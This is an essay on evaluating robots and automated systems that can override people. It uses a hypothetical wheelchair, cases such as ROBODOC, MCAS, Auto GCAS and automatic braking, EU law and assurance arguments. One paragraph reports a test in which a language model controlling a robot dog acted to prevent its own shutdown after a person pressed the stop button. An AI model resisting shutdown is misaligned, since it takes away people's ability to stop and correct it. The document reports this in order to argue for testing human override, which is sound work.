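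A robot may also have to deal with a danger that appears only after it starts an acceptable task. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *IS-Bench*, using 161 simulated household scenes. When prompted to reason about safety, the models handled the risks better but often completed less of the task. The wheelchair's designers face the same trade-off when they choose a threshold.

Researchers at Google DeepMind gave models written principles and compared the models' judgements about robot behaviour with those of people (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*). With the best set of principles, the models agreed with people 84.3% of the time. That would be far too low for a safety device, though agreement with a group of raters is an imperfect measure of whether a judgement is right.

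There is much less evidence about whether robots obey orders to stop. In 2026, Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, reported a test in which a language model controlled a robot dog on patrol. In 3 of 10 trials with the physical robot and 52 of 100 in simulation, the model acted to prevent a shutdown after detecting that a person had pressed the shutdown button. Ten trials are too few to give a reliable rate (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%). Palisade also designed the test to find out whether this could happen at all, so the figures do not show how often it would happen in a product. But even one such failure matters for a robot whose safety case relies on people being able to stop it.

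Companies have replaced many of the models in these tests, and newer ones may do better. Evaluators should therefore test the exact model in the robot, along with its instructions and sensors, and repeat the tests whenever the supplier changes any of them. They should also vary the wording, the room and the speaker, because sending a model the same sentence 59 times does not provide 59 independent trials. Each dangerous request should be paired with a harmless one that sounds similar.

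If the wheelchair's makers added a language model so that the user could speak to the chair, they could let the model suggest a route or explain why the chair stopped. Whatever the model does, the user should still be able to override the chair with the joystick or turn it off with the power switch. Testers should try both controls while the model is giving the motors the opposite command.

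## Surgical robots, aircraft and cars: where evaluation failed or worked

Surgeons, pilots and drivers already use machines that can override them or act in ways they cannot easily correct. Some have been in service for decades, long enough to compare the checks made before release with what happened afterwards. The checks missed serious faults in a hip-surgery robot and in the software of the Boeing 737 MAX. They worked much better for a fighter jet's ground-collision system and for automatic braking in cars.

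### ROBODOC and what the X-rays missed

ROBODOC mills a cavity in the thigh bone (femur) to hold the stem of an artificial hip. The surgeon chooses the implant and its position beforehand on a computer model of the patient's bone. In the operating theatre, she fixes the leg in place, lines the robot up with the bone and starts it. From then on, she can pause, stop or recalibrate the robot but cannot physically control what it does, according to the *Product Review* (2014) from ECRI, an American organisation that evaluates medical technology.

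The robot follows the surgeon's plan, so it doesn't contradict her. But if the milling tool starts to press on a muscle, she cannot ease it away as she could with her own hand. She can only press the emergency button, which helps only if she notices the problem in time.

The ETHICBOTS project cites a US trial of robotic surgery with 120 patients. Operations took an average of 258 minutes with the robot and 122 without it, and patients lost 1,189 mL of blood with the robot and 644 mL without it. The femur cracked in three of the manual operations and in none of the robotic ones. The implants fitted better after robotic milling.

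The trial's 1998 report supports most of this. It covers 136 hip replacements at three hospitals, 127 of which the researchers followed for a year and 93 for two. They confirm the cracks and the better fit, and attribute the longer surgery and heavier bleeding to surgeons learning the technique. The figure of 122 minutes is doubtful because a later account of the same trial gives 134 minutes for manual surgery. *Robotics in Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Bullock, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of 300 patients, which does not match the original report either.

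The robot probably did prevent cracks, although three cracks in the manual group against none in the robotic group is weak evidence by itself. If three cracks had occurred at random among the 127 hips, all of them would have been in the manual group about 11% of the time. However, the same researchers report 900 robotic hip replacements in Germany without a crack, which supports a true rate below about 0.33%. In a Japanese trial with 78 hips in each group, surgeons cracked five femurs while shaping the bone by hand, and *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* reports that the difference between the groups was statistically significant.

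Concentrating on fit was natural because ROBODOC was designed to improve it, and because X-rays show it clearly enough for a radiologist to score without knowing which patients had the robot. But X-rays show muscle poorly, and the robot's plan described only bone. The tool has to enter the femur from the top, close to where the gluteus medius attaches. This muscle keeps the pelvis level when a person walks, and damage to it can cause a limp or let the hip slip out of its socket. A patient whose X-ray showed a perfect fit could therefore still be unable to walk properly.

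Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003) compared robotic and manual hip replacement in a randomised trial with 154 patients. By the usual measures, the robot did well. Patients' legs differed in length by an average of 0.18 cm after robotic surgery and 0.96 cm after manual surgery, and the robot's stems were straighter. But 11 of 61 patients in the robot group had a dislocated hip, compared with 3 of 80 in the manual group. Eight of the 61 needed another operation because of repeated dislocations or a pronounced limp. Only two patients in the manual group needed another operation, both because of infections. In every repeat operation, the surgeons found that the gluteus medius tendon had torn.

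The figure of 61 leaves out 13 patients whose operations the surgeons converted to manual surgery because the robot failed. This could bias the comparison, but even if none of the 13 had a dislocation, the rate would be 11 in 74, or about 15%, roughly four times the manual rate. As the conversions show, surgeons could stop the robot and take over when it had obviously failed, but this power was little use against damage that nobody noticed at the time.

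Measuring how patients felt might not have revealed the damage either. Honl and colleagues found no difference between the groups on any of three hip scores two years after surgery. One of them, the Harris hip score, runs from 0 to 100 and gives at most 11 points for walking without a limp. If 8 patients out of 61 lost all 11 points, the group's average would fall by only about 1.4 points. An evaluator who looked at the average would probably dismiss the difference as noise.

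Later trials have not confirmed that ROBODOC is generally more dangerous than manual surgery. *Clinical, functional, and radiological outcomes of robotic assisted versus conventional total hip arthroplasty* (Ruangsomboon, Ruangsomboon and colleagues, 2024) combined eight randomised trials, seven of them with ROBODOC, and found no important difference in major complications, repeat operations or function. But the estimates are very imprecise. The risk of a major complication with the robot could plausibly be anything from about a fifth of the manual risk to nearly three times as high. The paper also counted dislocations, loosening and fractures together, so fractures the robot prevented could offset dislocations it caused.

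The surgeons' route to the hip may explain part of the disagreement. Honl's surgeons approached from the front and side, whereas most of the others approached from behind. The robot may have been especially harmful when used with the front-and-side route. This would still count against the evaluation, because hospitals were free to use either route.

### Compulsory trials and the US clearance

The ETHICBOTS researchers wanted randomised trials to be compulsory for robots like this one. Some of their evidence came from a lawyer for patients, who would meet people who had been hurt but seldom those who were walking normally. This evidence could show that injuries occurred but not how common they were, which is a good reason to want a trial. By March 2001, more than two years before Honl and colleagues published their trial, one hospital in Frankfurt had used the robot in more than 3,800 hip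 operations.

Randomisation alone would not have been enough, however. The first US trial was randomised, and ROBODOC still appeared safe. A compulsory trial would also have to measure muscle strength, limping and dislocation, and to follow every patient assigned to the robot, including those whose surgeons switched to manual surgery. Before the trial, there should have been a search for anything in the tool's path that the robot could not detect.

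In a 2006 ROBODOC case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled that doctors who use a new method must tell patients that it may carry unknown risks. The patient still lost because her doctors had told her about the risk of nerve damage, the injury she suffered.

The project described the United States as stricter than Europe, saying that US regulators required clinical trials before a surgical robot could be sold. ROBODOC's history partly supports this. Its maker ran two US trials, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) did not clear the robot for hip replacement until August 2008.

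But the legal test was weaker than the project's account suggests. The company used the 510(k) route, in which a maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. FDA's *Medical Device Safety and the 510(k) Clearance Process* describes this standard as comparative, whereas full approval requires an independent demonstration of safety and effectiveness. Reviewers consider clinical data "as appropriate", so a randomised trial is not always necessary.

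The *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness* (2008) that ROBODOC's maker, Integrated Surgical Systems, filed for the clearance compares the robot with three other devices. One is da Vinci, whose arms copy the surgeon's hand movements during the operation. The filing states that da Vinci uses no plan made in advance, but still treats the two as equivalent. It also says ROBODOC works "under direct control by the surgeon", which is hard to reconcile with ECRI's description. An evaluator interested in overrides needs to distinguish between guiding a tool and being able to stop it.

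The filing's main evidence from patients was again fit, alignment and Harris hip scores. It does not mention muscle damage or the trial by Honl and colleagues, which was then five years old. The US process produced more trials than Europe's had, but did not require anyone to answer the question the German trial raised.

According to Ruangsomboon and colleagues, several countries have since phased out ROBODOC because of its limited benefits. Bullock and colleagues report that MAKO is now the most widely used hip robot. The surgeon moves MAKO's arm herself, and the robot resists if she tries to leave the planned area. In one sense, MAKO overrides her more than ROBODOC did, because it blocks her hand. But she can feel what the tool is doing, and it stops cutting when she stops moving it.

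Experts still disagree about whether the newer robots prevent dislocations. In *Asia-Pacific expert consensus on robotic-assisted hip and knee arthroplasty* (2026), 93% of the delegates agreed that robots do not significantly reduce dislocations. *Robot-assisted total hip arthroplasty*, a review from the same year, cites a comparison of more than 16,000 matched patients in which 0.09% of the robot group and 0.39% of the manual group returned to hospital with a dislocation. Matching cannot rule out other differences between the groups, such as more experienced surgeons choosing the robot.

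### MCAS and the Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down because one sensor gave false readings.

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward. These engines tended to lift the nose when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. Boeing added MCAS to make the aircraft handle more like its predecessors. The software moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, without requiring the pilots' approval.

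MCAS's authority grew during development. According to the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's final report on the MAX (2020), Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. That version activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The low-speed version no longer needed the g-force signal and could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

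US aviation rules do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe, but designers can rely on one sensor if its failure would be less serious. Boeing could use one sensor for MCAS because it classified an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", a category well below catastrophic. Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and respond within about four seconds. If they took much longer, both the classification and the decision to use one sensor would be wrong.

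MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second. A pilot who responded in four seconds would face about 1.1 degrees of movement, but one who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5. According to the House committee, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 took more than ten seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) also found that Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor failure that would cause it. On a real aircraft, a false angle-of-attack reading can also trigger speed and altitude warnings and the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall. The pilots on the accident flights therefore had to diagnose several problems at once, rather than the single problem presented in the simulator, and most of the warnings indicated problems other than the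 stabiliser.

Pilots could counteract MCAS in two ways. They could move the stabiliser back with a switch on the control column, but MCAS could activate again five seconds after they released the switch. They could also cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches between the seats and then move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also stopped the automatic system from pushing the nose down, but this did not work against MCAS. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

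Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) describes how two crews handled the same faulty aircraft. On the evening before the crash, a third pilot was travelling in the cockpit. The crew eventually cut the power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely, but their report to the mechanics did not mention cutting the power. The next morning, another captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. He then handed control to his first officer, who made smaller corrections, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

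After that crash, Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reminded pilots about the cut-out switches. The Ethiopian crew used them, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel by hand against the force of the air. They apparently restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The crashes had other causes besides MCAS. The Indonesian investigators also criticised the crew's coordination and the repair of the sensor. US and French investigators thought that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to the crew's failure to control the aircraft's speed. These criticisms are reasonable, but they don't justify Boeing's assumption, because a safety case that depends on pilots has to allow for the mistakes that qualified pilots make.

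A fairly simple test would probably have exposed the fault. Testers could have given the full simulator a false angle-of-attack reading, with all the warnings it triggers, and recorded how ordinary airline pilots responded. They would have needed to do this after the 2016 change, because testing the weaker version could not justify the stronger one. The Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the change but key certification engineers did not.

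When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required MCAS to compare both sensors, to act only once for each high reading, and never to exceed what pilots could counter by pulling on the column. These requirements limit what MCAS can do when it is wrong, and Boeing could have made the same changes before selling the aircraft.

### The F-16's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control from pilots much more forcefully than MCAS did, and pilots generally welcome it. It entered service on F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it started a recovery at that moment, and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g.

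Auto GCAS mainly protects pilots who have lost consciousness or become disoriented. During a training flight over Arizona in 2016, a student passed out in a hard turn. His aircraft dived faster than sound while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the aircraft out of the dive, and the student regained consciousness in time to take control again.

Engineers at NASA, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin gave the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System three requirements, in order of priority: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. Not impeding the pilot ranked above avoiding collisions because fighter pilots fly low on purpose and would have switched off a system that kept interrupting them.

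The second requirement set a strict limit on nuisance activations, which are automatic recoveries that begin while the pilot is still in control of the situation. In flight tests, pilots flew towards the ground and judged when an automatic recovery would have bothered them. The engineers concluded that the system should wait until about a second and a half before it would be too late to recover. By then, a conscious pilot who knew where the ground was would almost always have pulled up. Pilots can cancel a recovery with a switch on the stick or turn the system off.

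By the early 2020s, the Air Force and Lockheed Martin credited Auto GCAS with saving about a dozen aircraft. That count comes from the system's buyer and builder, but it is more credible than most claims about prevented accidents. Flight recorders show the dive, the recovery and the absence of any pilot input, which leaves little doubt that the aircraft would have crashed. The system can't prevent every crash. For example, it does not detect other aircraft, and it depends on the accuracy of its map.

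Waiting until the last moment works because almost nobody intends to hit the ground. A pilot who is still diving at that point has probably made a mistake or passed out. This reasoning does not apply to the hypothetical wheelchair at a kerb, because many users intend to go over the edge.

Auto GCAS had a clear purpose that pilots knew about, a limit on needless interventions that pilots had helped to set, and a quick way for pilots to cancel it. It also acted briefly and then returned control. MCAS lacked the first three and activated repeatedly. These differences matter more than how much force each system could use.

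### Automatic emergency braking

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies a car's brakes when its sensors detect an imminent collision and the driver has not responded enough. It began as an option on expensive cars in the 2000s. Ordinary drivers now use it without special training, and many probably don't know how it works.

Jessica Cicchino (2017), a researcher at the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared police-reported crashes of the same car models with and without collision warnings and automatic emergency braking (AEB). Cars with both systems hit the vehicle in front about 50% less often, and crashes of this kind that caused injuries fell by 56%. Cars with only a warning hit the vehicle in front 27% less often. The difference suggests that the override itself prevented many crashes, although drivers who paid extra for the technology may also have been more careful.

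Data from newer cars also show a benefit. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers share data with the US government, reported in 2025 that AEB had reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46% in cars from model years 2015–2017 and by 52% in those from 2021–2023. The results for pedestrians are weaker. Cicchino (2022) found that AEB with pedestrian detection reduced pedestrian crashes by 27%, but found no benefit on unlit roads in the dark, where many pedestrians die.

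AEB adds to the driver's own braking rather than replacing it, so preventing only half of these crashes does not necessarily mean poor sensitivity. Crash data also have an advantage over track tests because they include any harm from drivers who rely on AEB too much.

Needless braking is harder to count, because usually nobody is hurt and nobody files a report. In 2022, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints that the cars had braked for no apparent reason. Six of the complaints alleged collisions. The number of needless stops is almost certainly far higher than the number of complaints. On a fast road, though, a sudden stop can lead to a rear-end crash.

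Regulators now test automatic emergency braking (AEB) for both failures to brake and false activations. The US standard that NHTSA issued in 2024, which most new cars must meet by September 2029, requires a car to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at speeds of up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. Two further tests check for false activations. In one, the car drives over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, and in the other, it passes between two parked cars. AEB may not add more than 0.25 g of braking in either test.

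These two tests are useful, but they cannot show how often a car will brake needlessly on real roads. A car could pass both and still brake for the shadow of a bridge. A regulator would need records from many thousands of hours of ordinary driving to estimate the rate.

The international rules for cars, UN Regulation No. 152, also require that the driver be able to interrupt emergency braking through a deliberate action that shows she is aware of the situation, such as pressing the accelerator hard. If the carmaker lets her switch the system off, doing so must take at least two deliberate steps, and the system must come back on the next time she starts the car. The wheelchair's joystick gesture at a kerb follows a similar idea.

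Some drivers panic and press the accelerator by mistake, and a car that treats this as deliberate will let them crash. Designers have to choose how hard or how long the driver must press to override the car, and the right choice depends partly on who else is in danger.

### How the four cases compare

| Machine | What it could do | How a person could countermand it | The check that mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
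| ROBODOC | Mill bone to the surgeon's plan | Pause or stop it, but not steer it | Missing: a trial that measured muscle damage and followed every patient |
| MCAS | Push the nose down repeatedly | Trim against it, or cut power to the stabiliser motor | Missing: a simulator test with a false sensor reading and ordinary pilots, after Boeing increased its authority |
| Auto GCAS | Take control briefly to avoid the ground | Press a switch on the stick, or turn it off | Done: flight tests of when pilots found a recovery needless |
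| AEB | Brake to avoid or soften a collision | Press the accelerator hard, or in some cars turn it off beforehand | Done: comparisons of crash rates on real roads. Still weak: measuring needless braking |

Four cases cannot prove a general rule, especially since people study famous failures more closely than machines that worked. The aircraft and car cases do support some conclusions about robots used by untrained people, but evidence from the failures applies to those robots better than evidence from the successes.

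Professional pilots who had spent years practising for emergencies could not work out what MCAS was doing and stop it in time, so a designer should not assume that a wheelchair user or a night nurse will manage with a similarly confusing robot. The comparison isn't perfect, because a wheelchair is much slower and its user can often just wait. But the extra time helps only if she knows what has happened and what she can do about it.

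The success of Auto GCAS is much weaker evidence about untrained users. Fighter pilots are fit, carefully selected and highly trained, and they practise with the system. It is also designed to keep them from hitting the ground, which they obviously want. A care-home resident may have had no training, may have forgotten what the robot is for, and may want something its designers never considered.

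AEB is the best evidence that an override can work among the general public. But drivers have passed a test, roads have lanes and rules, and a needless stop usually delays a driver by a few seconds. A wheelchair user may face dozens of kerbs on a single trip, and can't get out and walk if the chair won't move. ROBODOC's patients are more like the resident with dementia than drivers are, because they had to rely on someone else to notice that something was wrong.

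Cars also have evidence that most robots lack, because the police record crashes, insurers record claims, and there are millions of similar cars to compare. No comparable records exist for a care robot that refuses a request or a wheelchair that stops short of a table. A maker could therefore release a robot with ROBODOC's faults and receive only scattered complaints, which it could easily blame on difficult users.

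## Approving the release and monitoring the robot in use

In the European Union, the makers of the hypothetical wheelchair could probably sell it without anyone outside the company examining its override. EU guidance puts ordinary powered wheelchairs in the lowest risk class for medical devices, where manufacturers check their own products and declare that they comply. The law still restricts the makers, but it leaves most of the decision about override authority to them and their evaluator.

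### What EU law requires

In July 2026, EU lawmakers changed several of the relevant dates through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It amends the AI Act and *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation. The table gives the position in October 2026.

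| Law | When it applies | Effect on override authority |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 (prohibited practices) | Since February 2025 | Forbids a few kinds of manipulation |
| AI Act, Article 14 (human oversight) | From 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, and from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification | Limits it: somebody must be able to countermand the system |
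| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027, with further AI requirements by 2 August 2028. The Machinery Directive of 2006 applies until then | Limits it and requires records |
| Medical Device Regulation | Since May 2021 | Limits it indirectly, by weighing benefits against risks |
| Product Liability Directive | To products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 | Neither forbids nor limits it, but makes injuries more costly for the maker |

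Article 14 deals most directly with who prevails when a person and a robot disagree. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it in a safe state. They need these powers only "as appropriate and proportionate", and they need not be the people whom the robot overrides. A care home could comply by giving a nurse the stop control for a robotic wheelchair, while the resident using it would have no more say than before. The makers would also have to work out what counts as a safe state, since stopping the wheelchair in the middle of a road would be dangerous.

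The Omnibus also includes a grace period. A maker that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling the same model without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. The grace period gives makers a reason to release early and to avoid redesigning a poor countermand later.

Article 14 would probably not apply to the wheelchair. AI in a regulated product counts as high-risk only if it is the product itself or a safety component of it, and product law requires an outside body to assess the product. The law does not require this for the wheelchair. If engineers wrote the wheelchair's stopping rule by hand, its software may not count as AI, because the Act does not cover programs that only carry out rules people have written. MCAS followed rules of that kind. A machine can therefore have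 a great deal of authority over people and still fall outside Article 14.

The European Union also redefined "safety component" in the Omnibus. Software that only provides convenience or assistance does not qualify unless its failure would endanger someone, but software intended to prevent injuries does. Drop detection should therefore qualify, even though a maker who wanted to avoid scrutiny might call it "driving assistance" and argue, as LUCI's maker did, that a failure leaves the user no worse off than in an ordinary chair.

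Article 5 is the only one of these provisions that bans anything outright. Among other things, it bans AI that exploits a person's age or disability to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. That might cover a care robot that frightens a confused resident into staying in bed, but not a wheelchair that brakes automatically.

The Machinery Regulation covers warehouse robots and many other machines, but not weapons, military and police machines, road vehicles or most household appliances. A machine whose behaviour evolves through learning must stay within a defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record its safety-related decisions and keep the records for a year. CEMA, which represents farm machinery makers, explains that the supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position.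 An unofficial copy of the technical requirements, on the Italian website Certifico, includes a duty to avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which would be a good argument against making one person watch many machines for long periods.

The Omnibus moved machinery out of the part of the AI Act where Article 14 applies directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), that regulation is now the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine. Until the Commission adopts the new requirements, makers cannot know exactly how they will have to let people countermand a robot.

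Clinical robots come under the Medical Device Regulation. Their makers must show that the benefits outweigh the risks, and must take into account the skills of any untrained users. A surgical robot whose corrections caused more injuries than they prevented should fail this test. But the regulation has no rule about whose decision prevails when a robot and a competent person disagree. Medical devices stayed in the part of the AI Act where Article 14 applies directly, although the Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them out too. As the law stands, an AI-based surgical robot that needs outside assessment will have to comply with both laws from August 2028.

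The Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. An injured person can ask a court to make the manufacturer disclose evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume the product was defective. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect introduced by its own update. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and lost data. It does not compensate a wheelchair user whose only loss is that she could not reach her garden all summer.

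In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration puts powered wheelchairs in its middle risk class, so a maker normally needs the agency's clearance before selling one. This is stricter than EU law because a government reviewer has to read the file. But the reviewer applies the same comparative standard that ROBODOC met, and the United States has no general federal equivalent of Article 14. A reviewer could therefore find the chair as safe as an earlier model without asking whether a competent user can insist on going down a kerb.

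### Who assesses the robot, and who can object

Manufacturers alone assess many products, but for riskier ones EU law requires a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved and the manufacturer pays. EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety at work, lists the assessment routes for machinery. Under internal production control, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. In a type-examination, a notified body examines the design. Under full quality assurance, the notified body audits how the company designs and makes its products, and under unit verification, it checks an individual machine.

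A European Parliament summary of the Machinery Regulation lists safety components that learn among the products that an outside body must assess. Adding a high-risk AI component to a medical device, or to another product still directly under the AI Act, does not by itself require the maker to use a notified body.

A notified body checks whether a product meets the legal requirements. It cannot refuse a certificate because its staff think a robot should not stop an adult from fetching his own cigarettes. A member state also cannot keep a compliant machine off the market for reasons that the Machinery Regulation already covers. An ethical objection to a robot that meets every safety rule therefore has more force in a trial before the sale, or when somebody wants to use the robot afterwards, than during certification.

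Under the Medical Device Regulation, an ethics committee's negative opinion can stop a clinical trial in its country. If participants cannot consent for themselves, a legal representative must consent for them, and the researchers must still respect a refusal from anyone able to form an opinion about taking part. But a committee approves only research, so a company that can show its product complies without a clinical trial may never have to go before a committee.

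Ethicists may also disagree about the cases that matter here. Winfield and colleagues report that in one run of the ethical Turing test, agreement among five ethicists ranged from 75% to 100%. The ethicists disagreed most about whether to accept or challenge a patient's refusal of treatment. A committee should therefore publish its reasons and any dissent, since publishing only the outcome would hide how close the decision was.

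National law can restrict the use of a robot after it has gone on sale. EU member states may make rules to protect people who use machinery, provided the rules don't require changes to the machinery that conflict with the Machinery Regulation. In Germany, if a mechanical device deprives a care-home resident under legal guardianship of her liberty regularly or for long periods, a court must approve its use. A wheelchair that held such a resident at the stairs several times a day might therefore need a judge's approval, even if its paperwork was in order.

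Buyers can object too. A health service can refuse to pay for a chair whose override cannot be switched off, and that refusal may influence the manufacturer more than a philosopher's report would. The user can decline the override only if she can get a chair without it.

### Building the assurance argument

An assurance argument sets out why a system is acceptable for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Engineers have long written such arguments about safety. After the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, a public inquiry led the UK to require them for offshore installations.

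*A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from safety to ethics. The main claim in the pattern is that nobody affected by the system could reasonably reject the decision to use it in the intended setting. Under this standard, which comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, a person's objection defeats the claim only if they have a good reason for it, given that other people's interests matter as much as their own.

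The evaluator supports the main claim by showing that the system brings real benefits, causes no unjustified harm and does not unduly restrict anyone's autonomy. For each of these claims, the evaluator lists the groups affected and how the system affects them, then compares the lists to see whether the benefits, harms and restrictions are fairly distributed overall. Every step depends on transparency, because nobody can check a claim without information about the robot and the people who made decisions about it.

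Porter and colleagues use an imagined robo-taxi service to show how the comparison works. No group may bear only risks, so pedestrians and displaced taxi drivers must get some benefit or compensation. A group that gains very little must also receive compensation. If the planners cannot fix these problems, they should not run the service. They must also check that the service does not worsen existing inequalities, for instance by being inaccessible to disabled passengers.

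Finally, the planners and the people affected try to reach what the philosopher John Rawls called reflective equilibrium. They compare their intuitions about particular cases with their principles and the practical facts, changing the plan until everybody can accept it without an unpalatable compromise. In the taxi example, residents might agree if the city publishes air-quality data and promises to reconsider the service if air quality falls below an agreed standard. UK-RAS Network suggests that this reflection may be more practical after an accident, when people have a definite problem to discuss. The wheelchair's makers could get some of that advantage by discussing an imagined accident before release.

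Porter and colleagues do not define an "undue" restriction of autonomy, and they have no agreed thresholds for psychological harm or loss of privacy. They tried the pattern only on an imagined service. An evaluator who uses the pattern still has to decide when a robot may override someone. For the wheelchair, the rule is that a competent adult's final decision stands when the danger is mainly to her.

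The makers could start with a narrow main claim that competent adults who have chosen the feature may use it at kerbs and steps in town, and that nobody affected could reasonably reject this. The evidence in the table is invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The chair prevents falls | It stopped at 92 of 93 different dangerous edges. The test plan allowed one failure, so this supports a sensitivity above 95% | Only four of the edges had leaves or snow on them |
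| It rarely stops people needlessly | It stopped in 12 of 1,000 safe approaches, sampled from real journeys. This supports a specificity above 98% | None of the 12 stops happened in traffic |
| The user can always insist | A model checker found no sensor readings that disable her countermand. In a trial, 32 users each faced one staged stop, and all chose correctly, which supports an error rate below 9% | Only nine users with a tremor took part in a separate trial. All chose correctly, but nine successes support an error rate below only 28% |
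| The benefits and burdens are fairly shared | Pedestrians risk walking into a stopped chair, but they also gain from the separate feature that stops it from hitting them | Users on broken pavements had three times as many needless stops as other users |
| People can check these claims | Users can see their own records, and an outside reviewer has read the test reports | The company that makes the sensors will not disclose how its software works |

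Use by the resident with dementia needs a separate argument, because the chair would hold her until a carer came. Suppose the testers called carers 40 times at night. A carer arrived within five minutes 34 times, but the longest wait was 19 minutes. These results would disprove the claim that someone can promptly correct a mistaken hold, and better drop sensors would not shorten the wait.

An evaluator should approve a feature if the supporting claims hold for everyone in the intended group. If they hold only for some people or places, the evaluator should restrict the feature to those. If an essential claim fails and no restriction would make it hold, the evaluator should refuse approval.

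On this evidence, the evaluator should approve the stop at drops only for competent adults without a tremor, and tell them that nobody has properly tested it in snow. Adults with a tremor could use it with an attendant until more of them have taken part in trials. The evaluator should refuse to approve the hold for the resident. She could still have a chair that warns her and slows down, but she could then drive on, so the home would have to protect her at the stairs with something else, such as a gate or a member of staff. The makers could apply again for a home with enough carers at night.

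They should not be able to justify the hold by promising that homes will hire more staff. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits".

### Releasing the chair in stages

Trials cannot cover every pavement, so the makers should increase the number of users gradually:

1. **Twenty adults for four weeks.** An attendant walks beside each user and can stop the chair.
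2. **Two hundred adults for six months.** They use the chair alone, in towns with different kinds of pavement.
3. **General sale.** The makers continue to monitor the chair under the same rules.

EU law allows some testing of high-risk AI in real conditions before its release. For products directly under the AI Act, Article 60 requires, among other things, that people can effectively reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The Omnibus lets member states create their own testing schemes for machinery and certain other products, but this condition is not among those it carries over from Article 60. The schemes must still protect safety and fundamental rights to a high level, so a state could add the condition itself, and should do so for any robot that overrides people.

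The makers should decide before the first stage what would make them stop. Once they have customers and sales targets, they will find it easier to explain away bad results.

A chair can reach some thresholds by chance. At the invented rates used earlier, 20 users would give about 22 dangerous commands in four weeks. If the makers paused the release after three missed overrides, they would wrongly pause a chair with a true sensitivity of 95% about 9% of the time and correctly pause one with a sensitivity of only 80% about 85% of the time. Waiting for a fourth miss would reduce the wrong pauses to about 2%, but it would catch the less sensitive chair only about 67% of the time. Three is the better choice because pausing a trial with 20 people has few drawbacks.

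The threshold for needless stops can come from the earlier calculation of benefits and harms. Overrides stop being worthwhile when the false-alarm rate reaches

f = (p × sensitivity × H) / ((1 − p) × C)

With the same invented figures as before, and with C at 5 because users think a fall is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, f is about 3.8%. The makers should act before the rate gets that high, so they might set the limit at 3%.

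A complete set of invented thresholds could look like this:

| Event | What the makers do |
|---|---|
| One confirmed case of a chair ignoring a competent adult's countermand | Switch every chair with that software to warnings only |
| One serious injury caused by an override | Do the same until an independent investigator has reported |
| Three missed overrides in the first stage, or more than 10% of dangerous commands missed in any later three-month period | Switch all chairs to warnings only and test the sensors again |
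| Needless stops in more than 3% of safe commands in any group of users over a month | Switch that group's chairs to warnings only |
| More than 30% of users turn the feature off, or users travel 20% less than before | Interview users and repeat the evaluation within a month |

One ignored countermand is enough because the makers claimed to have proved that it could not happen. The last row covers lost travel, which would not appear in accident reports.

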